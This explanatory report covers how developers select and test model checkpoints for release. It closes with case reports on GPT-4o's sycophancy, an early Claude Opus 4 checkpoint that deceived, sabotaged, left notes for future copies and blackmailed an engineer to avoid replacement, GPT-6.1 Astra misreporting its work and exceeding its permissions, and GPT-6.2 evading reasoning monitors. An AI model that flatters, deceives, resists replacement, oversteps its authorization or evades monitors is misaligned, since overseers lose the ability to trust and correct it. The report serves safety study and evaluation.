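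Results from language models give another reason for caution. Wen and colleagues compared several other measures of simplicity with their test results and found average correlations of 0.35 to 0.56. But they had picked the best layer of the network for each measure, and even random numbers reached about 0.4 when selected that way. Checkpoints that did well could be simple or complex. Wen and colleagues didn't test free energy itself, so it could still work better.

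### Calibration during pre-training

There is little reason to expect overconfidence to grow during single-pass pre-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends this argument to whole answers, predicting that a pre-trained model will be calibrated if it can tell from the question alone how likely it is to give each possible answer. The prediction doesn't cover models trained with reinforcement learning or models that reason at length before answering.

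*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured calibration at successive checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters. For next-token prediction, calibration error fell very early and stayed low while accuracy kept rising, so a checkpoint can be well calibrated long before it is accurate enough to be useful.

On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, calibration improved for most of the run but got worse at the last checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues suggest this may be a sign of overfitting. The result is weak evidence against the last checkpoint, though, because it is a single measurement and the model's answers were only slightly better than guessing.

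A model that is well calibrated before fine-tuning may not stay well calibrated afterward. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* varied the length of pre-training for image classifiers, using a complete learning-rate schedule for each length. After fine-tuning, the models with longer pre-training made fewer mistakes but had slightly higher calibration error.

More recently, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) tested public checkpoints of the open models Olmo 3 and Marin on trivia questions in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*. They measured confidence by adding up the probabilities of all the phrasings of the model's top answer. A correction fitted on early checkpoints almost eliminated the calibration error of the later ones. However, they pooled the later checkpoints, so overconfidence in one could have canceled underconfidence in another,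 and the result doesn't show which was best calibrated.

The same experiments show how much a model's knowledge can change near the end of pre-training. Over the last 10% of the run, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's accuracy rose only from 76.8% to 77.7%. But of 4,960 questions, it went from wrong to right on 255 and from right to wrong on 212. When one of two checkpoints was right and the other wrong, the right one had the higher confidence about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

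Wang and colleagues also trained small add-ons that let a model state its confidence. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, an add-on trained on the checkpoint 10% of the way through the run worked well on the last checkpoint, with an AUROC of 0.87. An add-on trained on the last checkpoint reached only 0.67 when they used it on the 10% checkpoint. A developer who returns to a much earlier checkpoint should therefore retrain the add-on.

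## Developers' published rules for choosing and testing a release

A developer releasing a product has to pick one model, and a few developers have published how they chose. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the engineering around reinforcement learning, distinguishes choosing a checkpoint within a run from deciding whether a new version should replace the current one.

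Some of the fullest accounts come from small teams. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) covers Japanese language models from the company Preferred Networks. *Paritok-4B* (Shi and Chen, 2026) presents a model that shortens files and program output before a coding assistant reads them. *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026) describes a Tamil chat model, and *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (Gatere, 2026) speech recognizers for Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) documents the choice of a pre-trained model.

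| Model | Candidates | Measure | Choice | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLaMo 2 | One checkpoint per 0.25 billion tokens of long-context training | Retrieval from long inputs; quality of Japanese text | Best balance of the two | Better retrieval should not cost general ability |
| Paritok-4B | Last five checkpoints | Seven scores, then four tests on real workloads | Step 2,000 of 2,538 | Only checkpoint to pass all four tests |
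| Agaram 2.5B | Checkpoints of the last fine-tuning run | Translation, tool use, identity, crisis replies and chat | Step 700 of 1,029 | Earliest one close to the best chat score, after a waiver |
| Kikuyu speech, version 13 | Best checkpoints kept during training | Word error rate on validation data | Best checkpoint | Slightly higher error at the last step |
| Dholuo speech, version 7 | Best checkpoints kept during training | Word error rate on validation data | Final export | A historical exception to the rule |
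| German–English model | Late checkpoints and averages of them | Ranking across benchmarks | Iteration 1,056,000 | Averages brought trade-offs and no decisive gain |

Four of the six chosen checkpoints came from before the end of training. In most cases the scores differed so little that the choice depended on how the team handled noise or weighed one ability against another.

### Combining several scores

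Preferred Networks had to choose a checkpoint while extending PLaMo 2's inputs from about 2,000 tokens to 32,000. The original design could not retrieve a fact more than 2,048 tokens back, so the company changed the architecture and continued pre-training. It tested every checkpoint on Phonebook, which requires finding one entry in a long list, and on pfgen-bench, which rates general Japanese writing from 0 to 1. Phonebook scores began to improve markedly after about a billion tokens of training, or four checkpoints. The team chose not to use the checkpoint with the highest Phonebook score.

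The report describes the chosen checkpoint as having the optimal balance, but gives no formula. Suppose one checkpoint scores 0.95 on retrieval and 0.75 on writing, and another scores 0.85 and 0.80. With equal weights, the first has the higher average, 0.850 to 0.825. If writing counts three times as much as retrieval, the second does, 0.813 to 0.800. Without the weights, nobody outside the company can repeat the choice, and a team that chooses the weights after seeing the scores can justify either checkpoint.

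*MetricX-24* (2024), Google's report on a model that grades machine translations, does give its weights. The team measured how often the model agreed with people about which of two translations was better. It did this for single passages (segments) and for whole translation systems, in three language pairs. It then kept the checkpoint c with the highest value of:

¾ × Σ segment accuracy(c) + ¼ × Σ system accuracy(c)

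The sums run over the language pairs. Google gave system accuracy the smaller weight because it varies more, so a rare spike could otherwise decide the choice. Suppose checkpoint A has average accuracies of 0.70 on segments and 0.85 on systems, while B has 0.67 and 0.91. Equal weighting would favor B by 0.790 to 0.775, but Google's weighting favors A by 0.738 to 0.730.

Neither rule sets a minimum for either score, so a large enough gain on one test can make up for a serious loss on the other. This is a problem if one of the tests measures safety. A developer can avoid it by first excluding every checkpoint below a fixed minimum and comparing only the rest.

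### When the scores can't separate the candidates

Shi and Chen's Paritok-4B can shorten a file segment or drop it completely. They expected training loss to be a poor guide for choosing a checkpoint, because it measures agreement with one reference output from a larger model, not usefulness to a coding assistant. They saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and tested the last five on 100 segments from software projects outside the training split. The table gives four of the seven scores. The last column, chrF, measures how many short character sequences an output shares with the reference.

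| Step | Agreement on keeping or dropping | Share of reference drops found | Size after compression | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 47% | 29% | 23.3% | 30.1 |
| **2,000 (released)** | 49% | 24% | 23.6% | 34.2 |
| 2,200 | **50%** | **32%** | **22.1%** | 33.2 |
| 2,400 | 49% | 24% | 23.1% | 34.4 |
| 2,538 (last) | **50%** | 20% | 25.0% | **34.8** |

With 100 segments, a score near 50% has a standard error of five points, so the first column can't show which checkpoint is best. None of the five checkpoints did as well as simply keeping every segment, which would have agreed with the reference 59% of the time. Shi and Chen say that step 2,200 was marginally the best overall and that a reader who repeats the comparison will reach the same result.

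The developers released step 2,000 because it was the only checkpoint to pass all four tests on live traffic. It also showed no structural fault. The last checkpoint did not follow the importance levels that the developers attach to segments. On one workload, it compressed segments at the most protected level more than those at the next level down.

This objection to the last checkpoint is weaker than it looks, because Shi and Chen found the same reversal in a mild form in their training data. Typical segments at the most protected level shrank to 37.9% of their size, compared with 40.8% at the next level. They concluded that training had not preserved the system of levels, and they don't claim that the released model follows it. The last checkpoint was also the least likely to drop segments. Shi and Chen call this the safer kind of error, since a missed drop only wastes tokens while a wrong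 one destroys information. The case for step 2,000 therefore depends mainly on the four workload tests, which are a small sample.

For the German–English model, the developers compared the checkpoint they had already chosen, iteration 1,056,000, with averages of late checkpoints. The average of all 13 checkpoints from the final stretch of training had the best overall rank, and an average weighted toward the later ones nearly tied with it. The developers still kept their original choice because the averages involved a trade-off and added no decisive capability. This fits the earlier finding that averaging does little once the learning rate has fallen.

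The highest score is an especially poor guide to which checkpoint is best if scores are unstable during training. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes picking the checkpoint with the highest validation score as common practice, but finds that scores often fluctuate substantially. It recommends averaging the weights of checkpoints or combining their outputs, which makes the results more stable without changing how the model trains.

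In *Robust Checkpoint Selection for Multimodal LLMs via Agentic Evaluation and Stability-Aware Ranking*, Xu, Li and Salas (2026) study models that handle images as well as text. They treat choosing a checkpoint as a decision that must hold up even when evaluation results are uncertain. They argue that fixed benchmarks often fail to match real use and give no reliable estimate of uncertainty, particularly on tasks that involve reading text in images. Their method combines selected real-world data with structured judgments by a language model, and takes stability into account when ranking checkpoints.

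Stability across rounds of testing can change which checkpoint a developer chooses. Suppose three rounds give checkpoint A scores of 80, 79 and 81, and checkpoint B scores of 88, 76 and 79. B has the higher average, 81 compared with 80, but A has the higher worst score, 79 compared with 76. A developer who wants to avoid a bad release might reasonably choose A. The ranking still depends on what the tests measure, since a checkpoint can be perfectly stable while giving the same harmful answer in every round.

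### A rule that no checkpoint met

Kumaresan and colleagues fixed their selection rule for Agaram 2.5B before the short trial runs that preceded the final one. They had already opened an earlier version to the public for four days, and the new model had to match that preview version. The rule worked as follows:

1. Translation between Tamil and English must be no more than 1.0 chrF point worse than the preview model's in either direction.
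2. The model must make no mistakes on a set of questions about its identity or on a set of messages from people in distress.
3. Its score for using tools, such as a calculator or a lookup, must be at least as high as the preview model's.
4. Among the checkpoints that meet these conditions, take the earliest one within 2 points of the best chat score.

Under the first three conditions, a gain in chat cannot make up for a loss elsewhere. The fourth allows for noise and then favors the checkpoint with less training, whereas Park and colleagues broke ties in favor of the later checkpoint.

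No checkpoint qualified. Those from step 700 to the last step, 1,029, failed because of one identity question, in which they accepted a user's false claim that the model had earlier called itself Gemma, the name of a Google model. The team waived this question, and step 700 was then the earliest checkpoint with a chat score close enough to the best of those remaining.

A different checkpoint from the same stretch of training would not have fixed the fault, and the published report lists the fault as a failure of the released model. But granting a waiver after seeing the results weakens a rule, because the team can see which candidate each possible exception would let through. A stricter team would have trained again, as Kumaresan and colleagues had done twice under an earlier set of conditions. In one round, none of four saved checkpoints met the requirement for tool use. In another, the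 model improved at conversation, but its score for translating into Tamil fell to 47.6 from the preview model's 54.3, so they didn't release it.

The developers wanted a stricter process because of their experience with the preview model. They had chosen it partly because a language model acting as judge rated 57 of its 100 replies usable, the best result in its group. Three more rounds of judging the same replies gave 46, 49 and 52. After the model's public release, about two thirds of the 491 exchanges recorded in the first two days went badly. For example, the model answered a greeting with a looping list of its own topics, and said in Tamil that it couldn't speak Tamil.

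For the new model, the team therefore kept 100 human-written prompts sealed until it had fixed its choice of step 700. It took the idea of separate development and sealed test sets from *Tülu 3* and *OLMo 2*, two earlier reports on openly documented models. The judge compared the new model's replies with those of the preview model and of the rejected model that was worse at translation. The written standard required a lead of at least 10 percentage points over each, with a 95% interval entirely above zero. The new model met this standard against the preview model, with a lead of 30 points and an interval from 14.5 to 45.0. It did not meet the standard against the rejected model, but the team still released it.

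Because the team published the rule, the waiver and the missed standard, readers can judge the decision. They can also see that the rule included no general test of whether the model refuses harmful requests. The report describes reliable refusal as an open problem.

### Breaking the rule by a tiny margin

Gatere's rule for the Kenyan speech models was simpler, to keep the checkpoint with the lowest word error rate on validation data. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. For version 13 of the Kikuyu model, Gatere released the checkpoint with the lowest rate, 41.163%, rather than the one from the end of the 70,000-step run, which had a rate of 41.244%.

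The project broke the rule with version 7 of the Dholuo model. It tested the final checkpoint and kept it for deployment, although its error rate was 33.949% and an earlier checkpoint's was 33.944%. The difference, about five errors in 100,000 words, almost certainly didn't affect users.

The published test result, a word error rate of 33.98%, comes from the same final export that the project preserved for deployment, so the tested and deployed models match. Replacing that export with the nominally better checkpoint after the test would have followed the selection rule more closely, but the published result would then have come from a different model than the one deployed.

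The Kalenjin model had a more serious problem because some recordings were in both its validation and test sets, so checkpoint selection had already used some of the test data. Gatere therefore presents the model's word error rate of 68.74% as a diagnostic, not an independent estimate. Keeping the two sets separate matters far more for the reliability of a published result than a gap of 0.005 points between checkpoints.

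### Replacing a version already in use

A new version can be better on average and still fail at something that worked before. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model on problems the model proposes itself, and uses a written release gate to limit this risk. A candidate must pass four checks on material it did not train on. One check compares the candidate with every earlier release on that release's own test questions and allows accuracy to fall by at most 0.05.

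The comparison with every earlier release matters because, if each version only had to stay within five points of the one before, ten versions could lose up to 50 points without any of them failing. The system also records which model each release came from and can return to it with one command, so mistakes are easier to reverse.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how Microsoft tests models that suggest changes while a programmer types. The team first replays recorded editing sessions. One group of these tests contains known bad suggestions, and a model's score is the share it avoids. Because such tests don't perfectly predict what happens in use, the team also runs A/B experiments, which give different versions to different users and compare the results.

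In one experiment, a new model and changes to the editor together reduced the number of suggestions that each user dismissed by 10.06%, but the result was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of measures tested. In another, the team kept the same checkpoint and only stopped the editor from repeating suggestions that the user had ignored, and dismissals fell by 22.40%. The percentages can't be compared directly because the experiments had different comparison groups. Still, the second experiment shows that the software around a model can considerably change its effect on users. Developers should therefore approve a checkpoint together with the settings they tested it with.

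An A/B experiment exposes real users to the new version, so it comes too late to be the first safety test for a model that could do serious harm. It is better suited to finding faults that are frequent and easy to reverse, such as unwanted suggestions.

### The highest score across several checkpoints

Large developers also have to consider whether any version of a new model has dangerous abilities. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a published account of the model's testing, Anthropic describes testing several checkpoints and reporting the highest score across them. Unlike the uses of checkpoints above, this is meant to show how capable the model could be, not which checkpoint to release.

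The logic is simple if the released checkpoint r is among the tested checkpoints C. If s(c) is the measured score of checkpoint c on a dangerous task, then:

s(r) ≤ highest s(c) among all c in C

Selection optimism tends to inflate the highest score. For a dangerous ability, this overestimate errs toward caution, because a developer that prepares its safeguards for the highest score will usually prepare for a somewhat more capable model than the one it releases.

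The following invented example shows what such a report can and can't establish:

| Checkpoint | Dangerous biology tasks solved | Hacking tasks solved | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 62% | 0.04 |
| B | 55% | 48% | 0.12 |
| C (released) | 47% | 51% | 0.09 |
| Highest score reported | 55% | 62% | not reported |

The reported scores of 55% and 62% are valid upper limits for checkpoint C, but no single checkpoint achieved both, so the bottom row does not accurately describe the released model's abilities. The scores also do not measure C's calibration error, which is more than twice that of A.

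Knowing that no checkpoint solved more than 62% of the hacking tasks also doesn't show how the released one behaves, such as how often it refuses to attempt them or whether it admits that it is unsure. A developer could also report the worst refusal rate and the worst calibration error across all checkpoints. Those would be valid limits on the measured scores too, but the released checkpoint's own results would be more useful to users.

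The inequality also does not cover checkpoints outside the tested set. If training continues after the tests, the later model may be more capable than any tested checkpoint. The mode-hopping in Olmo 3 shows that neighboring pre-training checkpoints can differ sharply, although the experiments did not test for such swings late in post-training. If the tests don't bring out the models' full abilities, every score will be too low, including the highest.

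### Testing one version and releasing another

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview also describes red-teaming, in which testers tried to make an earlier version of the model misbehave. The company judged that version comparable to the released one. Testing an earlier version saves time, because human testers may need weeks and developers often keep training in the meantime, but its value depends on what "comparable" means.

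If 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help from the earlier version all fail, the true success rate for attempts of that kind is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Applying this limit to the released version requires evidence that the two versions respond to attacks in the same way, and similar benchmark scores are weak evidence for that. Wen and colleagues' two checkpoints differed widely in robustness after identical safety training, and Ruan and colleagues' two differed in calibration despite nearly equal accuracy.

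It would help to rerun the red team's attempts on the released version to see whether old attacks have started to work, which a program can easily do by resending the saved prompts. This would not reveal new weaknesses, because people develop their attacks by reacting to a particular model's answers. A smaller round of new human testing on the released version could find some of those.

A model's published benchmark results can also come from different weights than the ones released. The fine-tuning results in *UL2* (2022), Google's report on a 20-billion-parameter language model, generally came from more than one checkpoint. Google therefore released three checkpoints it had found "consistently pretty good". Any one of them may not reproduce every published score.

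Averaging checkpoints creates a new model, so tests of the original checkpoints don't cover it. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a release made this way. The developers trained three copies of one checkpoint on about 6 billion tokens, with different data orders and learning rates, and averaged the results. When they tested the average, it solved 68.4% of the problems in MATH-500, or 80.2% when it could reason first, and beat each of the three runs. Preferred Networks also merged several versions of PLaMo 2 after preference tuning, so the long-context checkpoint it had selected was an intermediate step toward the released models.

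Compressing a model by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory, changes the model again. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* states that its models lost little accuracy when quantized. But small changes to the raw scores can alter a model's confidence without altering many of its answers, so similar accuracy doesn't show that the compressed model is as well calibrated as the original. Kumaresan and colleagues also offer an 8-bit version that runs on an ordinary computer, and many users will run only that version.

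Even the way a model runs can differ between selection and use. Gatere selected checkpoints by their errors on complete recordings, but the deployed speech models transcribe sound as it arrives, using only about one second of the audio that follows. He therefore ran the final tests in streaming mode, which checks the release under realistic conditions. These tests don't show whether another checkpoint would have been better at streaming.

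The release gate in *The Frontier Must Grow* includes a check against deploying the wrong file. The running service must report the candidate's digest, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file does. It must also give the same answers as the tested model on at least 75% of up to eight questions. The digest is a much stronger check, since a model could answer two of eight questions differently and still pass.

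A developer could publish the digest of the weights along with its test results. Outsiders could then confirm that an openly released model is the one the developer tested. For a model available only through a website, users would have to trust the developer or an auditor who has access to the servers.

### What developers don't disclose about calibration

None of the selection rules described here tests calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, not even the broadest rule, from Kumaresan and colleagues. Preferred Networks compared retrieval and writing, Shi and Chen compared compression and agreement with a reference, and Gatere counted word errors. A highest score for a dangerous ability doesn't measure calibration either.

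As a result, readers of these accounts can't tell whether an earlier checkpoint had more reliable uncertainty estimates than the released one, or whether a late checkpoint would have been just as good after temperature scaling. They also can't tell whether the teams accepted worse calibration to get better scores.

The extra computation required is not a convincing reason for omitting calibration, at least on multiple-choice tests. Kumaresan and colleagues scored these tests by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers. A developer could rescale the same probabilities to add up to 1 and compute calibration from them, without asking the model any more questions.

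A useful disclosure would compare all serious candidates on the same questions, giving each one's accuracy, its calibration error before and after temperature scaling, and a measure of how well its confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. It would also identify the released checkpoint and state whether the developer used those questions to choose it.

Outsiders can compare a model's checkpoints only if the developer releases their weights. Ettinger and colleagues chose which Olmo 3 checkpoints to keep after mid-training by doing two 100-billion-token runs in parallel, merging models and evaluating the results. To make such decisions less sensitive to noise, they grouped related tests together, added examples to the noisy ones and removed some altogether. They also released the intermediate checkpoints from every stage, so Wang and colleagues could study the model's calibration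 during pre-training without the developer's help.

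## Case reports: releases withdrawn, refused or cancelled

Developers seldom publish results for models they decide not to release. Outsiders mostly learn about such models when something goes wrong in public or a developer describes its own mistakes. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 include a comparison between a newer model and an older one.

| Model | Versions compared | Main finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
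| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Two versions with separate post-training | The newer version flattered users | OpenAI released it, then returned to the older version |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | An early checkpoint and the final one, with changes to the training in between | The early checkpoint readily deceived and sabotaged in tests | Anthropic released the final checkpoint |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Early internal versions and the final one | Early versions took some problematic actions | Anthropic gave the final version only to selected partners |
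| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A new model and its predecessor | The new model was more deceptive and exceeded its permissions | OpenAI cancelled the release |

Only the two Anthropic cases compare different points in one model's development. In the two OpenAI cases, the older version was a finished product already in use.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Three days later, OpenAI began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company had reviewed the update and why the review failed.

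Each update to GPT-4o involved new post-training, so OpenAI was choosing between separately trained versions. Its engineers typically tested many small changes one at a time, combined them in a single model, and then put that model through four kinds of checks:

1. **Offline evaluations.** Prepared sets of questions measured mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality.
2. **Expert testing.** Experienced staff talked with the model at length and judged whether it behaved as it should.
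3. **Safety evaluations.** These mostly tested whether the model would help a malicious user, and also covered its answers about subjects such as suicide and health. A bad result could block the launch.
4. **A/B tests.** A small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how much they used the model.

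OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track long-term progress than to block launches. It had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although some of its researchers were studying related problems.

The update did well on the offline evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few people's impressions, despite its good scores. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

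The A/B test was a weak check on this fault because it counted the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users that the update had added as a training reward. If people tend to approve of flattery, training on their ratings makes flattery more common, and the added flattery then improves the test results. Park and colleagues' selection rule has a similar weakness because it reuses the judge from training.

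Averages can also hide rare but serious failures. Suppose users compare 1,000 pairs of answers and prefer the new version's answer in 550 of them. The new version would win the test even if ten of those 550 answers encouraged someone to stop taking a necessary medicine. Finding those ten answers requires a test designed to detect harmful advice.

OpenAI believes the problem came from several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. This resembles the overoptimization seen in reinforcement learning experiments.

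OpenAI watched early use for two days after the launch, and by Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a fault lasting a few days could affect many people.

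OpenAI then changed its rules so that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can block a launch. Testers' judgment can now stop a release even if the A/B results are good. The company also added sycophancy tests, planned an early trial for volunteers, and promised to announce even small updates.

The case shows that a newer version can be less safe than the one it replaces, and that several favorable measures can all miss the same fault. Gao's curve makes it plausible that an earlier checkpoint of the new version would have been better, since flattery may have increased as training continued. But OpenAI published no results for intermediate checkpoints, so the case doesn't show this.

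The case also doesn't show how often updates go wrong. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch. If this was the only bad one, the observed failure rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 72%. Even that interval understates the uncertainty, since we are discussing this series of updates only because one of them failed.

### The early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4

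An earlier checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 was more dangerous than a later one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes tests on several checkpoints, which it calls "snapshots". Anthropic gave an early one to Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests AI models for deception and sabotage.

Apollo placed the model in simulated situations where deception would help it achieve a goal. Apollo found that this checkpoint used strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. In some runs, the model tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. It sometimes kept up the deception when questioned afterward. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy this checkpoint, even inside the company.

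The tests don't show how the checkpoint would have behaved in ordinary use. Most of Apollo's prompts told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and some scenarios were visibly artificial, with company names like "SocialMedia Co." Apollo also thought the model's attempts would probably have failed in practice. Still, Anthropic was very concerned about how much worse the checkpoint did than Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model.

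Anthropic attributes most of the result to a broader tendency of early checkpoints to obey harmful system prompts far too readily. When a system prompt told them to act as a shopping assistant for illegal markets, they ordered fentanyl and stolen identities in a simulation and searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset with harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset, but also had to make several other training changes before the problem was largely under control.

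The final model was safer than the early checkpoints in several respects, though some faults remained:

| Behavior | Early checkpoints | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Helping to sell sham medical products when the system prompt asks for it | Complied almost every time | Complied much less often, at about the rate of earlier Claude models |
| Goals the model states when pressed | Ranged from silly to malicious, including ending human civilization | Usually harmless |
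| Prefilling attacks | Serious weakness | Slightly worse than earlier Claude models |
| Continuing an escape from Anthropic's servers that seems to be under way | Present | Still largely present |
| Apollo's deception and sabotage tests | More strategic deception than in any model Apollo had studied | No results |

The last row shows the biggest gap in the evidence. Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It believed the model would behave roughly like other deployed models in the situations Apollo tested, mainly because of its own automated audit. In that audit, an AI model posed as a user and tried to provoke bad behavior in 414 conversations, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored the results.

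The audit included scenarios similar to Apollo's, so its results are evidence of improvement. But Anthropic had used a few prompts from these audits in reinforcement learning, so the test was not fully independent of the training. The company expected the effect to be small and added new audit instructions as a precaution. Rerunning Apollo's own scenarios would have given a more direct comparison.

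A final checkpoint that is safer than earlier ones can still be worse than an older model. In one test scenario, the final Opus 4 learned that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when it had read that its replacement shared its values. Earlier Claude models did this less often. Anthropic built the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement, so the rate is weak evidence of how it behaves in normal use.

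Anthropic got its safer model by finding a fault, tracing part of it to missing data and changing the training. If the run had continued without the missing dataset, the last checkpoint might have had the same fault. Both checkpoints come from one model's development, but the training procedure changed between them, so the case doesn't show that later checkpoints are safer just because they have been trained for longer.

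Going back to an earlier checkpoint can't fix every fault. An early version of Opus 4 occasionally acted as though it were in a fictional scenario from Anthropic's research on AI deception, and mentioned a chicken company called Jones Foods. Anthropic believes the cause was about 150,000 published transcripts from that research, which had entered the pre-training data. Every post-training checkpoint started from weights trained on that data. Further training on a small, targeted dataset removed most of the behavior.

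Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, decided what level of safeguards the model needed. The company then released the final version with stricter protections than it had used for earlier models.

### Earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a few problematic actions by early internal versions of the model. It describes the final version as, by nearly every available measure, the best-aligned model Anthropic had trained, meaning that its behavior came closest to what the company intended.

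The Mythos Preview case is weaker evidence for later checkpoints than it may seem. The claim about alignment compares the model with Anthropic's previous models, not with its own earlier checkpoints. A few incidents also can't establish a rate, because employees may have used the early versions for longer or for different tasks. As with Opus 4, the evidence favors later checkpoints, but the size of the improvement is unclear.

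Better behavior also didn't mean lower risk. Anthropic judged the overall risk from misaligned behavior to be very low but higher than for its previous models, because Mythos Preview could do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaved. A simple formula shows how this can happen:

expected harm = number of harmful actions × average harm per action

Suppose an older model takes four harmful actions in 100,000 tasks, each causing one unit of damage, and a newer model takes two, each causing five units. The newer model misbehaves half as often, but its expected harm is 10 units, compared with 4 for the older model. A developer who compares checkpoints only by how often they misbehave could therefore choose the riskier one, especially if the checkpoints differ in ability.

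Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, so for the first time Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing an early version's alignment before releasing it widely to employees. The main worry was that the model could damage the company's systems. The version passed, and internal use began on February 24, 2026. Anthropic later found problems in its safety processes through this use.

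In April, Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the general public, mainly because of its skill at hacking, which included finding and exploiting unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company instead gave access to organizations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. Its safety policy did not require this restriction.

An earlier checkpoint might not have solved this problem. It might have been less able to break into computers, but it might also have behaved less reliably.

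### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on September 28, 2026, that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behavior in internal tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without asking for further instructions.

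*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the cancelled model was supposed to be a major improvement at working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on telling users about its work. Jain also said that safety involves a trade-off.

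Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), an article from a Hungarian news site, explains that OpenAI designed the model to keep going when it met an obstacle. In one test, the model tried to use a tool or service without proper permission. The design goal may have contributed to this problem. An agent that gives up less easily will complete more tasks, but it also has more reason to treat a missing permission as another obstacle.

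OpenAI's results had been improving before this setback. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, it published results from a test based on the July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test gives a model a very difficult or impossible task and checks whether it stays within its limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards used in the live product, went beyond its limits in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6.1 then did worse on some safety measures.

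Origo reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes acted outside its assigned task in simulated cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. But OpenAI found that it kept to more safety restrictions overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-6 Astra stayed available after the cancellation. OpenAI had judged the newer model to be worse on particular kinds of behavior, but Astra also carried significant risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems.

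The comparison was again between a new model and one already in use. The published accounts give no results for other checkpoints from GPT-6.1's training. If persistence and the tendency to ignore limits grew together during training, an earlier checkpoint could have been safer but would probably have been less useful. If the fault came from the data or the reward, it could have been present in every usable checkpoint. Origo adds that OpenAI may use the underlying model for further training, so cancelling a release doesn't necessarily end a model's development.

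OpenAI did not hold back every model in the 6.1 series. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on October 26, covers GPT-6.1 Terra and includes tests of whether the model deceives users and respects warnings.

### The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, nearly two months after cancelling GPT-6.1. In the meantime, it paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

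GPT-6.2 Astra was not clearly safer than GPT-6 Astra, which had stayed in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model performed about as well on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1, although a comparison with GPT-6 can't show whether GPT-6.2 was better than the cancelled model.

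OpenAI also found that the new model had become less resistant to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its refusals. The company responded by changing which high-risk requests the model refuses. In some tests, GPT-6.2 was better than GPT-6 at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

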